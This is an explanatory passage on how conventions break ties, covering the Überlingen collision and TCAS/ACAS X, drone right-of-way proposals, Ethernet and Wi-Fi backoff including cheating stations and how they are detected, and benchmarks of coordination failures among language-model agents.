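The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Either plan could have separated the aircraft, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had issued no advisories. It also assumed that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

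In Aumann's theory, a player can also infer something from a recommendation about what the other player will do, because both players' recommendations come from the same draw. The Tupolev's commander could not infer the Boeing's movements from the controller's instruction, because the Boeing's crew was following TCAS instead. His own TCAS advisory would have been a better guide, but the BFU thought he might not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction.

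His choice was understandable. The controller's instruction came seven seconds before the advisory, sounded urgent and mentioned the other aircraft. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, twice pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. After the first remark, the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had learned about TCAS in class and on the ground but had never practised with it in a simulator, and Russia didn't require it on domestic flights.

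The written rules were also inconsistent. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, yet prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. ICAO warned against such manoeuvres in a technical annex, but its operating procedures let pilots use their own judgement.

Russia's right-of-way rule was another possible source of conflict. If two aircraft were on collision courses at the same altitude, a pilot who saw the other on the left had to descend, and one who saw it on the right had to climb. The Boeing was to the Tupolev's left, so under this rule the Tupolev had to descend and the Boeing had to climb, the reverse of what TCAS advised. Under ICAO's rule, which applied in Germany, the Boeing had to give way. The BFU quoted the Russian rule but didn't list it among the causes.

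TCAS chose the directions based on a height difference of about 50 feet. The Boeing was lower, so sending it down kept the aircraft from crossing paths. The units didn't need to compare addresses. If both had chosen the same direction, the Boeing's unit would have reversed because its address was higher.

The BFU placed much of the responsibility on how the Zurich centre worked at night. One controller was handling all the traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. The controller's instruction to the Tupolev to descend came at least a minute late. He also told its crew to look for the other aircraft ahead to the right when it was to the left.

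The controller didn't know about either advisory. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after it appeared, partly because the radio frequency was busy. By then the controller had turned to an Airbus crew calling on another frequency.

TCAS could reverse both advisories after a wrong response, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended almost side by side, so they never met this condition. Version 7.1 of TCAS, whose standards the industry approved in 2008, added logic to recognise this situation.

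### Which instruction prevails

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory whatever a controller says before, during or after it. ICAO has since adopted this rule. The FAA tells pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the flight or they can clearly see the other aircraft and be sure of staying clear of it. Even then, they must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

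Controllers have a matching duty not to contradict an advisory once a crew reports it. From that report until the encounter ends, they are also not responsible for keeping that aircraft at the standard distance from others. Both rules depend on the controller hearing the report. In 2004 the BFU recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically.

Warnings of nearby ground or dangerous changes in the wind take priority over TCAS, whose voice alerts stay silent while those warnings are active. In those cases, avoiding the other aircraft could mean flying into a more immediate danger.

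Pilots also have to understand what an advisory means. Version 7.0 sometimes announced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" when the crew needed to climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots increased their vertical speed instead, bringing the aircraft closer together. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off", although this is often a larger change than necessary. As with the meaningless symbols in Duffy, Lai and Lim's experiment, a shared signal is of little use if people don't know how to respond to it.

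TCAS reliably keeps aircraft apart only if pilots respond to its advisories as intended, and they don't always do so. The FAA notes that pilots manoeuvred against the displayed advisory both at Überlingen and in a near collision over Japan in 2001. The BFU quotes a warning in the manufacturer's guide for pilots that a late or reluctant response could greatly reduce or cancel the protection.

A wrong response to a TCAS advisory doesn't always lead to a near collision, because many advisories go to aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. A pilot who can see the other aircraft may judge that there is no danger, but can't tell from the advisory alone whether the case is harmless. If the other crew is obeying its own advisory, a manoeuvre in the wrong direction can remove the separation that crew is trying to create.

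Compliance also depends on the maneuver an advisory calls for. According to the FAA, pilots did not follow most of the early advisories for a climbing aircraft to descend or a descending one to climb. Many of these aircraft were probably about to level off at different altitudes. Version 7.0 therefore first told such crews to limit their climb or descent, which they were likely to do anyway. It gave a stronger instruction only if they didn't respond or the danger increased.

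The system can prevent many accidents even with imperfect responses, since one aircraft's manoeuvre may be enough. The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. They also found that it would itself cause a few.

### ACAS X

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand and tested them in millions of simulated encounters. For its successor, ACAS X, they wrote a model of how two aircraft are likely to move and assigned penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of advice. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. In flight, the unit looks up these precalculated penalties and combines them with its current estimate of where the aircraft are.

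This method makes the trade-off between safety and false alarms explicit, and engineers can recalculate the tables when aircraft or traffic patterns change. But the quality of the advice depends on how accurate the model is and how well engineers choose the penalties for each outcome. If they assumed that every pilot would respond within five seconds, for example, the system would give poor advice to a crew that responded late or not at all.

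Different versions serve different aircraft:

| Version | Aircraft | US technical standard |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners and other large crewed aircraft | 2018 |
| ACAS Xu | Larger uncrewed aircraft | 2020 |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones | 2022 |

ACAS Xa can coordinate with aircraft that still carry TCAS because it uses compatible messages and the same kinds of climb and descent advisories, so an airline can install it before others do. A new system that ignored the old messages could recreate the problem at Überlingen, where the two crews followed different plans.

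ACAS Xu can also recommend turns, which helps because many uncrewed aircraft climb too slowly to avoid a collision by climbing alone. The version for small drones has to work without an airliner's equipment, which is too heavy and uses too much power for them. Avoiding a collision is a separate question from which aircraft should give way, and US regulators have proposed a new right-of-way rule for encounters between drones and crewed aircraft.

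### Drones and aircraft that broadcast their position

The existing American right-of-way rule, which NASA's *ROW Formalization* sets out, requires everyone operating an aircraft to watch for other aircraft when the weather permits. A drone's operator can't do this directly once the drone is out of sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, to make such flights routine. In January 2026 it reopened public comment on who should yield.

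The proposal would generally give these drones the right of way over crewed aircraft. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*, an article from an American law firm, and AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describe the exceptions. A drone would have to yield if the crewed aircraft was:

- broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out, a standard radio system, or by an approved portable device
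- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports
- taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport
- over a densely populated area.

Outside those places, priority would therefore depend on whether the crewed aircraft was broadcasting. The broadcast helps a drone detect the aircraft and keep clear, so this asymmetry isn't arbitrary like a difference in transponder addresses. A pilot can also gain both visibility and priority by buying a transmitter, but would gain nothing from having a different Mode S address.

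That gives pilots a reason to make themselves easier to detect. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) reports that Reliable Robotics, a Californian company that develops large uncrewed aircraft, supports wider use of ADS-B Out and has suggested rebates to help pay for it. The company's own aircraft would carry the equipment and so have priority over small drones.

The proposal would not let the drones broadcast by ADS-B Out. A pilot without a transmitter would have to give way to a small drone that might be hard to see and would not appear on an ADS-B receiver. The pilot would want to yield, since a collision could be fatal, but could do so only after noticing the drone. If the pilot didn't notice the drone and the drone couldn't detect the aircraft, a right-of-way rule would not prevent a collision.

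AOPA objects that the proposal would not require drones to be able to detect and avoid every nearby crewed aircraft. Groups representing balloonists, parachutists, agricultural pilots and emergency medical crews have also raised concerns. Under ICAO's rules, a balloon has priority over every powered aircraft because it can't steer out of the way. Under the American proposal, a balloon without a transmitter could have to yield to a much more manoeuvrable drone.

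The FAA sent the final version of its Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, Harrison (2026) reported five days later in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. The text was not yet public, and it may differ from the proposal on who has to yield. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, later described the rule as still under review.

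## Random waiting times in Ethernet and Wi-Fi, and stations that cheat

Ethernet and Wi-Fi use chance to break ties between stations, the devices that share a cable or radio channel. Each station waits a random time before it tries again, a method known as backoff. Stations could use their unique addresses to break ties, as TCAS units do, but if the higher address always went first, a busy station with a high address could keep the others waiting indefinitely.

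Stations compete to use the channel for long enough to send one frame, a package of data that usually takes a few milliseconds at most to send. If two stations send at once, their signals overlap and neither frame gets through. If neither sends, the channel goes unused.

### Ethernet's backoff

In the original form of Ethernet, all stations shared one cable. A station with a frame to send first checked whether the cable was busy and, if so, waited until it was free. If two stations started almost together, both detected the collision, stopped, and followed these steps:

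1. Count how many times this frame has collided, and call the number n.
2. Draw a whole number at random from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. After the tenth collision the upper limit stays at 1,023.
3. Wait that many slots, each lasting 51.2 microseconds on a 10 Mbit/s network, and try again once the cable is free.
4. Give up on the frame after 16 failed attempts.

Engineers call this binary exponential backoff, because the range doubles with each collision. Two stations that have just collided for the first time each draw 0 or 1, so they collide again with probability 1/2. If they do, each draws from 0 to 3 and the probability falls to 1/4, then to 1/8 after another collision. The chance that they collide on all of the first four draws is about one in a thousand. A station doesn't need to know how many others are competing, because when there are many, repeated collisions spread them over a wider range of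 slots.

The stations randomize independently, as in the mixed equilibrium, so some attempts still end in a collision. When two stations draw different numbers, the one with the lower number starts sending and the other can detect that the cable is busy. They then follow something like the owner-wins rule. The station already sending continues, and the other waits, since interrupting would ruin its own frame as well.

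### How a recent winner keeps winning

Backoff treats stations alike in the long run but can favour one of them heavily for a while. Suppose stations A and B both have many frames to send. They collide, A draws 0, B draws 1, and A sends first. When A finishes, both try at once and collide again. A is now sending a new frame, which has collided only once, so it draws 0 or 1. B is still trying to send its old frame, which has collided twice, so it draws from 0 to 3. If A keeps winning, the odds move further in its favour:

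| Collisions of B's frame | B draws from | A goes first | B goes first | They collide again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0 to 7 | 81% | 6% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0 to 15 | 91% | 3% | 6% |

K. K. Ramakrishnan and Henry Yang analysed this capture effect in 1994. It occurs without either station cheating, because the rule resets the winner's collision count after each success while the loser's count keeps rising. The effect ends when A runs out of frames, when B happens to draw a short enough wait, or when B gives up on its frame after 16 attempts and starts afresh with the next one.

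Most Ethernet devices no longer face the problem, because each has its own cable to a switch and can send and receive at the same time, but Wi-Fi stations still have to share a radio channel.

### Wi-Fi's countdown

A Wi-Fi station can't easily detect a collision while it is sending, because its own signal drowns out the others. It therefore waits a random time before its first attempt, and treats a frame as lost if the receiver doesn't acknowledge it. In the procedure that Kyasanur and Vaidya (2004) describe in *Selfish MAC Layer Misbehavior in Wireless Networks*, a station draws a number from 0 to 31 and counts down by one for every slot in which the channel is idle. The station pauses the count while another station is sending, and sends its own frame when the count reaches zero. If the frame fails, the upper limit of the range, known as the contention window, rises to 63, then 127 and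 so on up to a maximum. After a success it returns to 31.

Suppose A draws 5 and B draws 12. A sends after five idle slots, when B has 7 left. If A then draws 20 for its next frame, B reaches zero first and sends when A has 13 left. The two private draws thus determine the order in which the stations send, and a station that has already waited continues from its remaining count. The two collide only if their counters reach zero together, which happens about 3 per cent of the time when both start a fresh countdown.

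This also weakens the capture effect. The winner has to draw a new waiting time after every frame, and B's range grows only after a collision, not when A merely goes first.

### What a cheat gains

A station that finds the channel busy has good reason to wait, but no comparable reason to draw its waiting time fairly, because other stations don't see the draw and a lower number gets it the channel sooner.

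Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues (2005), in *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks*, analysed cheats that draw their waiting times from a small range and don't enlarge it after a collision. A station that draws from W equally likely numbers sends in any given slot with probability 2/(W + 1). This probability is 0.061 for an honest station drawing from 0 to 31 (W = 32) and 0.222 for a cheat drawing from 0 to 7 (W = 8).

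The cheat gets a frame through when it sends and the honest station doesn't, which has probability 0.222 × 0.939, or 0.209. For the honest station, the probability is 0.061 × 0.778, or 0.047. The cheat gets about 4.4 frames through for every one that the honest station gets through.

The next table converts these probabilities to speeds. It assumes an older form of Wi-Fi at 11 Mbit/s, frames carrying 1,470 bytes, and about 1.6 milliseconds of channel time per frame, whether or not the frame collides. For simplicity, it also assumes that honest stations don't enlarge their range either.

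| First station draws from | Second station draws from | First station's speed (Mbit/s) | Second station's speed (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 31 | 0 to 31 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0 to 7 | 0 to 31 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| 0 to 7 | 0 to 7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 7 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Always 0 | Always 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both stations cheat mildly, they lose very little, because shorter waits leave the channel idle less often, which nearly makes up for the extra collisions. But each can then gain by cheating more. Against a station that draws its wait from 0 to 7, a cheat that cuts its own range to 0 and 1 raises its speed from 3.1 to 5.1.

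Čagalj and colleagues proved that if cheats choose their ranges once, and only to maximize their own speed, then in every Nash equilibrium at least one of them never waits. If exactly one never waits, it gets the whole channel. If two or more never wait, all of them get nothing, and none can do better by being the only one to change its range.

The hawk-dove game has no such equilibrium, because a dove that retreats from a hawk avoids an injury. Here a station that gives way to a rival that never waits gets nothing, just as it would by colliding. Yielding is better than colliding only if a collision has some further drawback, such as wasting battery power. *IEEE 802.11 LAN capacity incentives and incentive learning* found some support for this in simulations of stations that form beliefs about how the others will respond to incentives. Cooperation could emerge if the network was small enough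 and the stations gave enough weight to saving power.

A few cheats also greatly slow the stations that follow the rules. Kyasanur and Vaidya simulated eight stations sending to one receiver. When one station drew its waiting times from a quarter of the proper range, the other seven lost as much as half their speed.

### Network cards that broke the rules

This can happen even when users haven't tampered with their equipment. Bianchi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental assessment of the backoff behavior of commercial IEEE 802.11b network cards*, tested six widely sold cards and found that none followed the standard exactly. They built a programmable card to time the gaps between frames to the microsecond, and recorded 2,000 gaps for each card tested.

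They also measured each card's speed when it had the channel to itself, and then when it competed with the card that used an Atheros chipset. The standard implies 6.1 Mbit/s for a card on its own. The speeds here are for Windows:

| Chipset | Range of waiting times | Speed alone (Mbit/s) | Result against the Atheros card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralink | 0 to 7 | 7.0 | About four times as fast |
| Realtek | 0 to 7, at least some of the time | 6.9 | About equal |
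| Prism II | Standard, but often sent at once after another station | 5.8 | About 1.5 Mbit/s faster |
| Intel Centrino | Standard, with delays | 5.1 | About equal |
| Atheros | Standard, with delays | 5.0 | Not applicable |
| Broadcom | 0 to 15, with long delays | 4.7 | About equal |

The Ralink card's advantage is close to the 4.4 to 1 ratio that the formula gives for the same ranges. The Realtek card used the same short range when it was alone but had no advantage in competition. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that its software switched between two settings.

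Some of the departures look like engineering faults. Several cards sent late because the computer was slow to pass on the next frame, and these delays mostly disappeared when other traffic gave the computer more time. The Prism II card sent at once in more than a fifth of cases after a busy period, probably because of a mistake in its countdown. The short ranges are harder to explain as faults, and Bianchi and colleagues suggested that manufacturers may have chosen them to outperform competitors.

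The cards all used a now-obsolete version of Wi-Fi, and the researchers kept them sending constantly, which ordinary users rarely do. But the tests show that a maker can profit by breaking a convention that rival products follow. A buyer sees only that one card is faster, and the industry's certification scheme did not guarantee that cards followed the backoff rules.

### Telling a cheat from a lucky station

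An honest station draws a number from 0 to 7 a quarter of the time, so a single short wait doesn't prove that a station is cheating. An honest station would draw five short waits in a row only about once in a thousand times. A monitor can therefore identify a station that cheats heavily and persistently fairly quickly, provided it measures the waits correctly.

Kyasanur and Vaidya proposed that the receiver, rather than the station, draw the waiting time. The receiver sends it to the station, which must use it for its next frame. The receiver thus acts as a mediator that can check whether the station obeys. After a collision, the station calculates its next wait from a fixed formula, so the receiver can calculate that wait too.

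Suppose the receiver assigns a station a wait of 20 slots but observes a wait of only 10. It tolerates waits as short as 90 per cent of the assigned number, here 18 slots, so it records a shortfall of 8 and adds at least that much to the station's next wait. It concludes that the station is cheating if the differences between assigned and observed waits add up to more than 20 slots over the last five frames. A station that ignores the penalties builds up a larger shortfall and becomes easier to identify.

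In simulations with eight senders, these penalties held a cheat to roughly its fair share unless it skipped nearly all of its waiting time. The receiver almost always diagnosed cheats that skipped that much and could refuse their frames. Diagnosis was much less reliable for cheats that skipped less than half of each wait.

Kyasanur and Vaidya also tested a cheating station that shortened its waits a little more after every unpunished frame and halved the reduction after each penalty. The station usually escaped diagnosis but gained only a little speed, because the penalties didn't depend on a diagnosis.

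This scheme requires every station to use a modified form of Wi-Fi. *DOMINO* (Raya, Aad and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that needs changes only at the access point, the device that connects a Wi-Fi network to the internet. In tests, the program observed each station for 10 seconds, averaged its waits, and treated the station as suspect if that average was below 90 per cent of the access point's own average wait.

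They estimated that an access point serving 50 busy stations could record 350 waits from each in that time. If it measured them perfectly, an honest station's average would be 15.5 slots, give or take about half a slot, and the limit would be just under 14. An honest station would fall below the limit by luck about once in 1,200 periods, which with 50 stations would mean about 15 false alarms an hour. If the program required three suspicious periods in a row, an honest station would produce them by luck less than once in a billion times. A cheat drawing from 0 to 15 would average 7.5 slots and almost always be caught, while one that cut its waits by 5 per cent would usually go unnoticed but gain little.

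Luck is therefore less of a problem than measurement error. Suppose two stations are on opposite sides of an access point, too far apart to detect each other. While the first sends, the second keeps counting down because it detects no signal. The access point detects the first station's signal and doesn't count those slots as idle, so it calculates that the second station waited too briefly.

Kyasanur and Vaidya's receiver made almost no false diagnoses with no other traffic nearby, but noticeably more when there was traffic on both sides that some of the senders couldn't detect. They eliminated the false diagnoses in their tests by having the receiver count more doubtful slots as idle, but the adaptive cheat then escaped more often. Raya and colleagues also reduced false alarms by tolerating larger departures from the rules.

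A station with nothing to send causes a different error, since the access point can count its silence as a long wait. This error affects most downloads and web traffic, because senders pause to avoid overloading the network. Raya and colleagues added a second test that uses only the gap between two consecutive frames from a station, with no other station's frame between them. In simulations, each test worked well for one kind of traffic and was useless for the other, so the program needs both.

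They also built a working cheat by slightly modifying the software that controls a real network card. The cheat drew its waiting times from shorter and shorter ranges while competing with one honest station, and its speed rose at the honest station's expense. The access point could easily detect this from the average waits. The published trials involved only one cheat at a time.

Checking for short waits won't catch a station that jams its rivals' frames or acknowledgements so that they draw their waits from larger ranges. In a simulated download, a cheat jammed 30 per cent of the frames meant for another user and sent false acknowledgements so that the access point wouldn't resend the lost frames. The victim's speed fell to zero. The access point can expose this cheat by sending frames to stations that don't exist, since any acknowledgement of those frames must be forged.

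Short waits alone don't show who is responsible for them. An owner of the Ralink card would have looked like a cheat without changing anything. Raya and colleagues leave the response to the network's operator, who could inspect the device, charge a penalty, slow the connection or cut it off.

### Punishment by other stations

Where there is no operator, the stations themselves have to deter cheating. Čagalj and colleagues proposed that the stations jam any station that gets more than its share. Each station compares its speed with every other station's over an observation period. If one station was 50 per cent faster than the others for 20 seconds, they jam its frames for 10 seconds, so its average speed over the full 30 seconds is the same as theirs.

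The jamming station reads the address at the beginning of a frame before it starts jamming, so it can single out the cheat. The channel would have been busy during that time anyway, so the punishment does the other stations little harm. This makes the threat more believable than one that would hurt the punishers as much as it hurt the cheat.

In a simulation of 20 stations, ten were cheats, which did best when they all used a range of waiting times of 30. When one of them used a smaller range, the others jammed it, and it lost more than it had gained, so it did best by returning to 30. If it widened its range whenever the others jammed it, its speed rose from 7,650 to 11,577 bytes a second, and the other cheats' speeds rose by a similar amount.

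The ten honest stations got only 2,318 bytes a second each, a fifth of what the cheats got. The cheats had established a convention among themselves that benefited them at the expense of the stations that still followed the official one. Čagalj and colleagues expected honest users to eventually start cheating too.

The cheats can find a good shared range without knowing how many stations there are. In another simulation, seven cheats began with a range of 5. From time to time one of them widened its range slightly and jammed the others until they did the same. They stopped at 20, where their total speed peaked, because a further increase no longer raised their speed enough.

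However, speed is an unreliable guide to who is cheating. In a test with 30 stations drawing their waiting times from the same range, one was 6 per cent faster than another by chance, so a tolerance of 5 per cent sometimes led to unjustified jamming. Raya and colleagues rejected speed as a test because a video stream needs far more of the channel than a phone call. Čagalj and colleagues agreed that monitors should compare waiting times when stations have different needs.

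*Near-Optimal Deviation-Proof Medium Access Control Designs in Wireless Networks* (2010) describes a punishment that doesn't require jamming. During a review period, stations use the best shared range of waiting times, and each tests whether the others seem to be complying. A station keeps cooperating if the others pass its test, and otherwise stops waiting before it transmits for a time. This can deter any cheat that uses the same shortened range throughout, with little loss of efficiency. But the punishment blocks the whole channel, so a test that fails by chance hurts honest stations too.

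### Learning to take turns

Random waiting wastes time even if nobody cheats, because stations have to settle the same contest again for every frame. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2013), the computer scientists Ludek Cigler and Boi Faltings proposed a way for stations to learn a lasting arrangement from a shared random signal.

Suppose two stations share a channel, and in each round both observe the same random digit from 0 to 9. The digits have no preset meaning. Each station keeps a list of whether to send or stay silent on each digit, and at first both lists are set to "send" for all ten digits.

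When the digit 7 first comes up, the stations collide. Each then changes its entry for 7 to "stay silent" with probability 1/2. If only one changes, the other sends alone whenever 7 comes up from then on. If neither changes, they collide at the next 7. If both change, the channel is idle at the next 7, and both change back to "send". On average, the stations waste two and a half rounds on each digit, or 25 rounds for all ten digits, before every round has exactly one sender.

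The result is a correlated equilibrium, because the station that owns a digit does best by sending, and the other would only cause a collision by sending too. Unlike Aumann's mediator, the source of the signal needs no information about the game, because the stations learn what each digit means.

More signal values make the outcome fairer but lengthen the learning period. With only one value, whichever station wins the first contest keeps the channel for good. With ten, each station wins five values on average, and there is an 89 per cent chance that neither wins more than seven. The stations can agree on what each value means more easily than Duffy, Lai and Lim's subjects could, because the stations all run the same program and get a clear result after every attempt.

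A selfish station could exploit that program by never changing an entry to "stay silent", because the other station would eventually stay silent for every digit. The scheme therefore makes it worthwhile for stations to obey once they have settled on a pattern, but not while they are learning it.

Cigler and Faltings later studied stations that also choose selfishly during the learning period. If the first winner keeps the channel permanently, a symmetric equilibrium wastes the channel's entire value. Staying silent brings a station nothing if the other sends, and only returns it to the same contest if the other is silent too. Since a station in this equilibrium must be indifferent between sending and staying silent, the contest can be worth nothing to either station. If the two take turns after the first win, the loser still gets a share and has less reason to keep colliding, so turn-taking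 can reduce waste as well as inequality.

Some networks assign turns directly. 10BASE-T1S, a form of Ethernet designed for uses such as cars, again connects several stations to one cable. One station can send a regular beacon, and after each beacon the stations take turns in the order of the numbers that the network's designer gave them. If a station has nothing to send, its turn passes after a very short pause. This removes collisions, but somebody has to number the stations in advance, which is easier in a car than in a café where people come and go.

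### Current Wi-Fi and stations that learn

The IEEE, which sets Wi-Fi's technical standards, published the standard for Wi-Fi 7 in 2025. Wi-Fi 7 stations still use random countdowns, but since Wi-Fi 6 an access point can also schedule when several stations send and which part of the channel each uses, so they don't have to compete for every frame. Wi-Fi 8, still in development, is meant to improve coordination between neighbouring access points, whose stations would otherwise compete with each other.

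Modern Wi-Fi also gives some traffic priority by letting it wait less. By default, a station draws a number from 0 to 3 for a voice call, from 0 to 7 for video and from 0 to 15 for ordinary data. The difference isn't arbitrary, because delay harms a call more than a download. But a station could label a download as a call to get shorter waits without visibly breaking the backoff rule. When this system was new, Raya and colleagues warned that it would make cheating harder to detect, because an access point may not have information about which range a station should use.

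Stations that learn their waiting times by trial and error could cause the same problem without anyone intending to cheat. The IEEE's Wi-Fi group has considered using neural networks to control access to the channel. A program trained only to maximize its own station's speed could learn to shorten its waits, and several such programs could end up blocking one another.

Whether cheating pays depends on how the other stations respond. *Thwarting Selfish Behavior in 802.11 WLANs* (2013) simulated ten stations, nine of which adjusted their ranges by a rule called GAS. The tenth used a fixed range. Even with the range that gave it the highest speed, it did no better than an honest station. A learning program would gain nothing from a shorter fixed range in such a network, but it would gain from one among stations that never respond.

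## Language-model agents competing for the same resource

Developers increasingly run several language-model agents at once. Each agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose its next action from a description of the situation. Two agents may try to edit the same file, call the same tool or drive through the same gap. Unlike Wi-Fi stations, they have no standard backoff procedure, so they can break a tie only by reasoning, by chance or by following a rule someone has given them.

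### Why copies of one model collide

The agents are often copies of a single model with nearly identical instructions, so in the same situation they tend to reason alike and try to take the same thing. After a collision, they also tend to draw the same conclusion, so they may all back off together and then collide again.

Randomness separates copies of a model only some of the time. Developers control it with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 a model always gives its most likely answer, and at higher temperatures it sometimes gives others. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on what this can achieve. If two copies independently pick one of eight items with the same probabilities, they choose the same item at least an eighth of the time. They reach that minimum by picking every item equally often. With only two items, they collide at least half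 the time.

To collect all eight items in four steps, the copies must choose different items at every step, with eight, six, four and then two items left. Their chance of doing so is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27 per cent. This limit applies to any model at any temperature, unless the copies' choices depend on something that distinguishes them.

Copies can also get stuck when each yields to the other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Waiting works well with assertive human drivers, but two cars with the same policy can both wait.

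### Five agents and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests agents on the dining philosophers problem, a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, they reach a deadlock, in which each waits for a fork that a neighbour won't put down.

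In the test, copies of one model played the philosophers. At each step an agent could grab the left fork, grab the right fork, put down what it held or wait. An agent with both forks ate and automatically released them. If two agents reached for the same fork, the one with the lower number got it. The researchers counted a run as a deadlock if every fork was taken and nobody had two, or if some agent still hadn't eaten enough after 30 steps. The models had no way to communicate in the basic version:

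| Agents | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when one acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

Agents that chose at random deadlocked least because they seldom all did the same thing at once. However, GPT-5.2 served about 50% more meals per step than they did. With only 20 or 30 runs for each model, the difference in deadlocks between GPT-5.2 and random play could be due to chance.

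Acting in turn breaks the tie, because each agent can see which forks are already taken. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed more often than not. About 36 per cent of its actions were waits, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini, and its agents often held a single fork until time ran out.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then took Gemini, the model that deadlocked most, and changed its instructions or let the copies talk:

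| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait at random before grabbing | 0% | 0.28 |
| Ordering rule | 0% | 0.73 |

The ordering rule required even-numbered agents to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents for the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork on the first step and one of them gets nothing, so the five can't all hold one fork each. The random wait, which works like backoff, also prevented every deadlock but left agents idle. Agents ate more than twice as many meals under the ordering rule.

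One round of messages didn't help, presumably because all the agents announced their plans at the same moment and couldn't change them after reading the others'. With three rounds, the agents could adjust to one another, and they did what they had announced 76 per cent of the time. Letting them remember earlier steps, without more messages, made no detectable difference.

These results come from a single model, with 20 runs for most of the changes, and no deadlocks in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 16 per cent. Five copies are also an unusually hard case. With ten agents and no other change, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90 to 10 per cent, because more agents have to act in step to tie up every fork.

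### A label is not yet a rule

The ordering rule specified how each agent should use a number it already had. A label without such instructions helps much less. In Yuan and colleagues' DivvyBench test, two copies of a model have ten steps to collect eight items. An agent gets a contested item only if the other agent doesn't choose it in the same step. A shared item needs both agents at once. The pair succeeds only if it collects all eight items.

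The researchers called one copy Leader and the other Follower, but these labels didn't specify which items belonged to the leader. With contested items and temperature 0, no pair finished, whether or not the copies had labels. Both copies went for the most obvious item, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

Another approach is to have each agent predict its partner's action and respond to it. But an agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly reproduces its own reasoning. The predictions were right only about 30 per cent of the time with contested items, compared with more than 90 per cent with shared items, where the agents could succeed without predicting anything.

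Yuan and colleagues' own method has each agent first work out whether the roles already divide the work, and whether each item calls for one agent or for both. The agent then derives a division for the whole team and takes the part that belongs to its role. For example, both copies might list the items in the same order, with the Leader taking the first and the Follower the second. At a temperature of 0.7, the pairs succeeded this often:

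| How the agents reasoned | Contested items | Shared items | Both kinds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the scene alone | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| By predicting the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| From role and scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Similarity helps the agents here, because copies that reason the same way derive the same division of work. The gain didn't require exceptional ability, since the model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is much smaller than the leading ones. However, it did depend on detailed instructions that named the ways a team might divide its work, which comes close to giving the agents a rule for choosing a rule.

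Some models find a tie-breaker without being given one if they can see their earlier failures. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed 3, 5 or 11 copies of a model in a ring. Each copy chose one of two colours and tried to differ from its neighbours. If all the copies start with the same colour and switch together, every clash remains. The agents could see past rounds and write notes to themselves.

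OpenAI's o3 learned to wait a turn to see whether its neighbours would switch first. Averaged over a run of 15 steps, it removed between 58 and 73 per cent of the avoidable clashes, depending on the size of the ring. The much weaker GPT-4.1 Nano removed less than 5 per cent. A simple program that changed colour at random, with a fixed probability of 0.3, removed more than either, at 75 to 83 per cent, but o3 was less likely to spoil a good arrangement.

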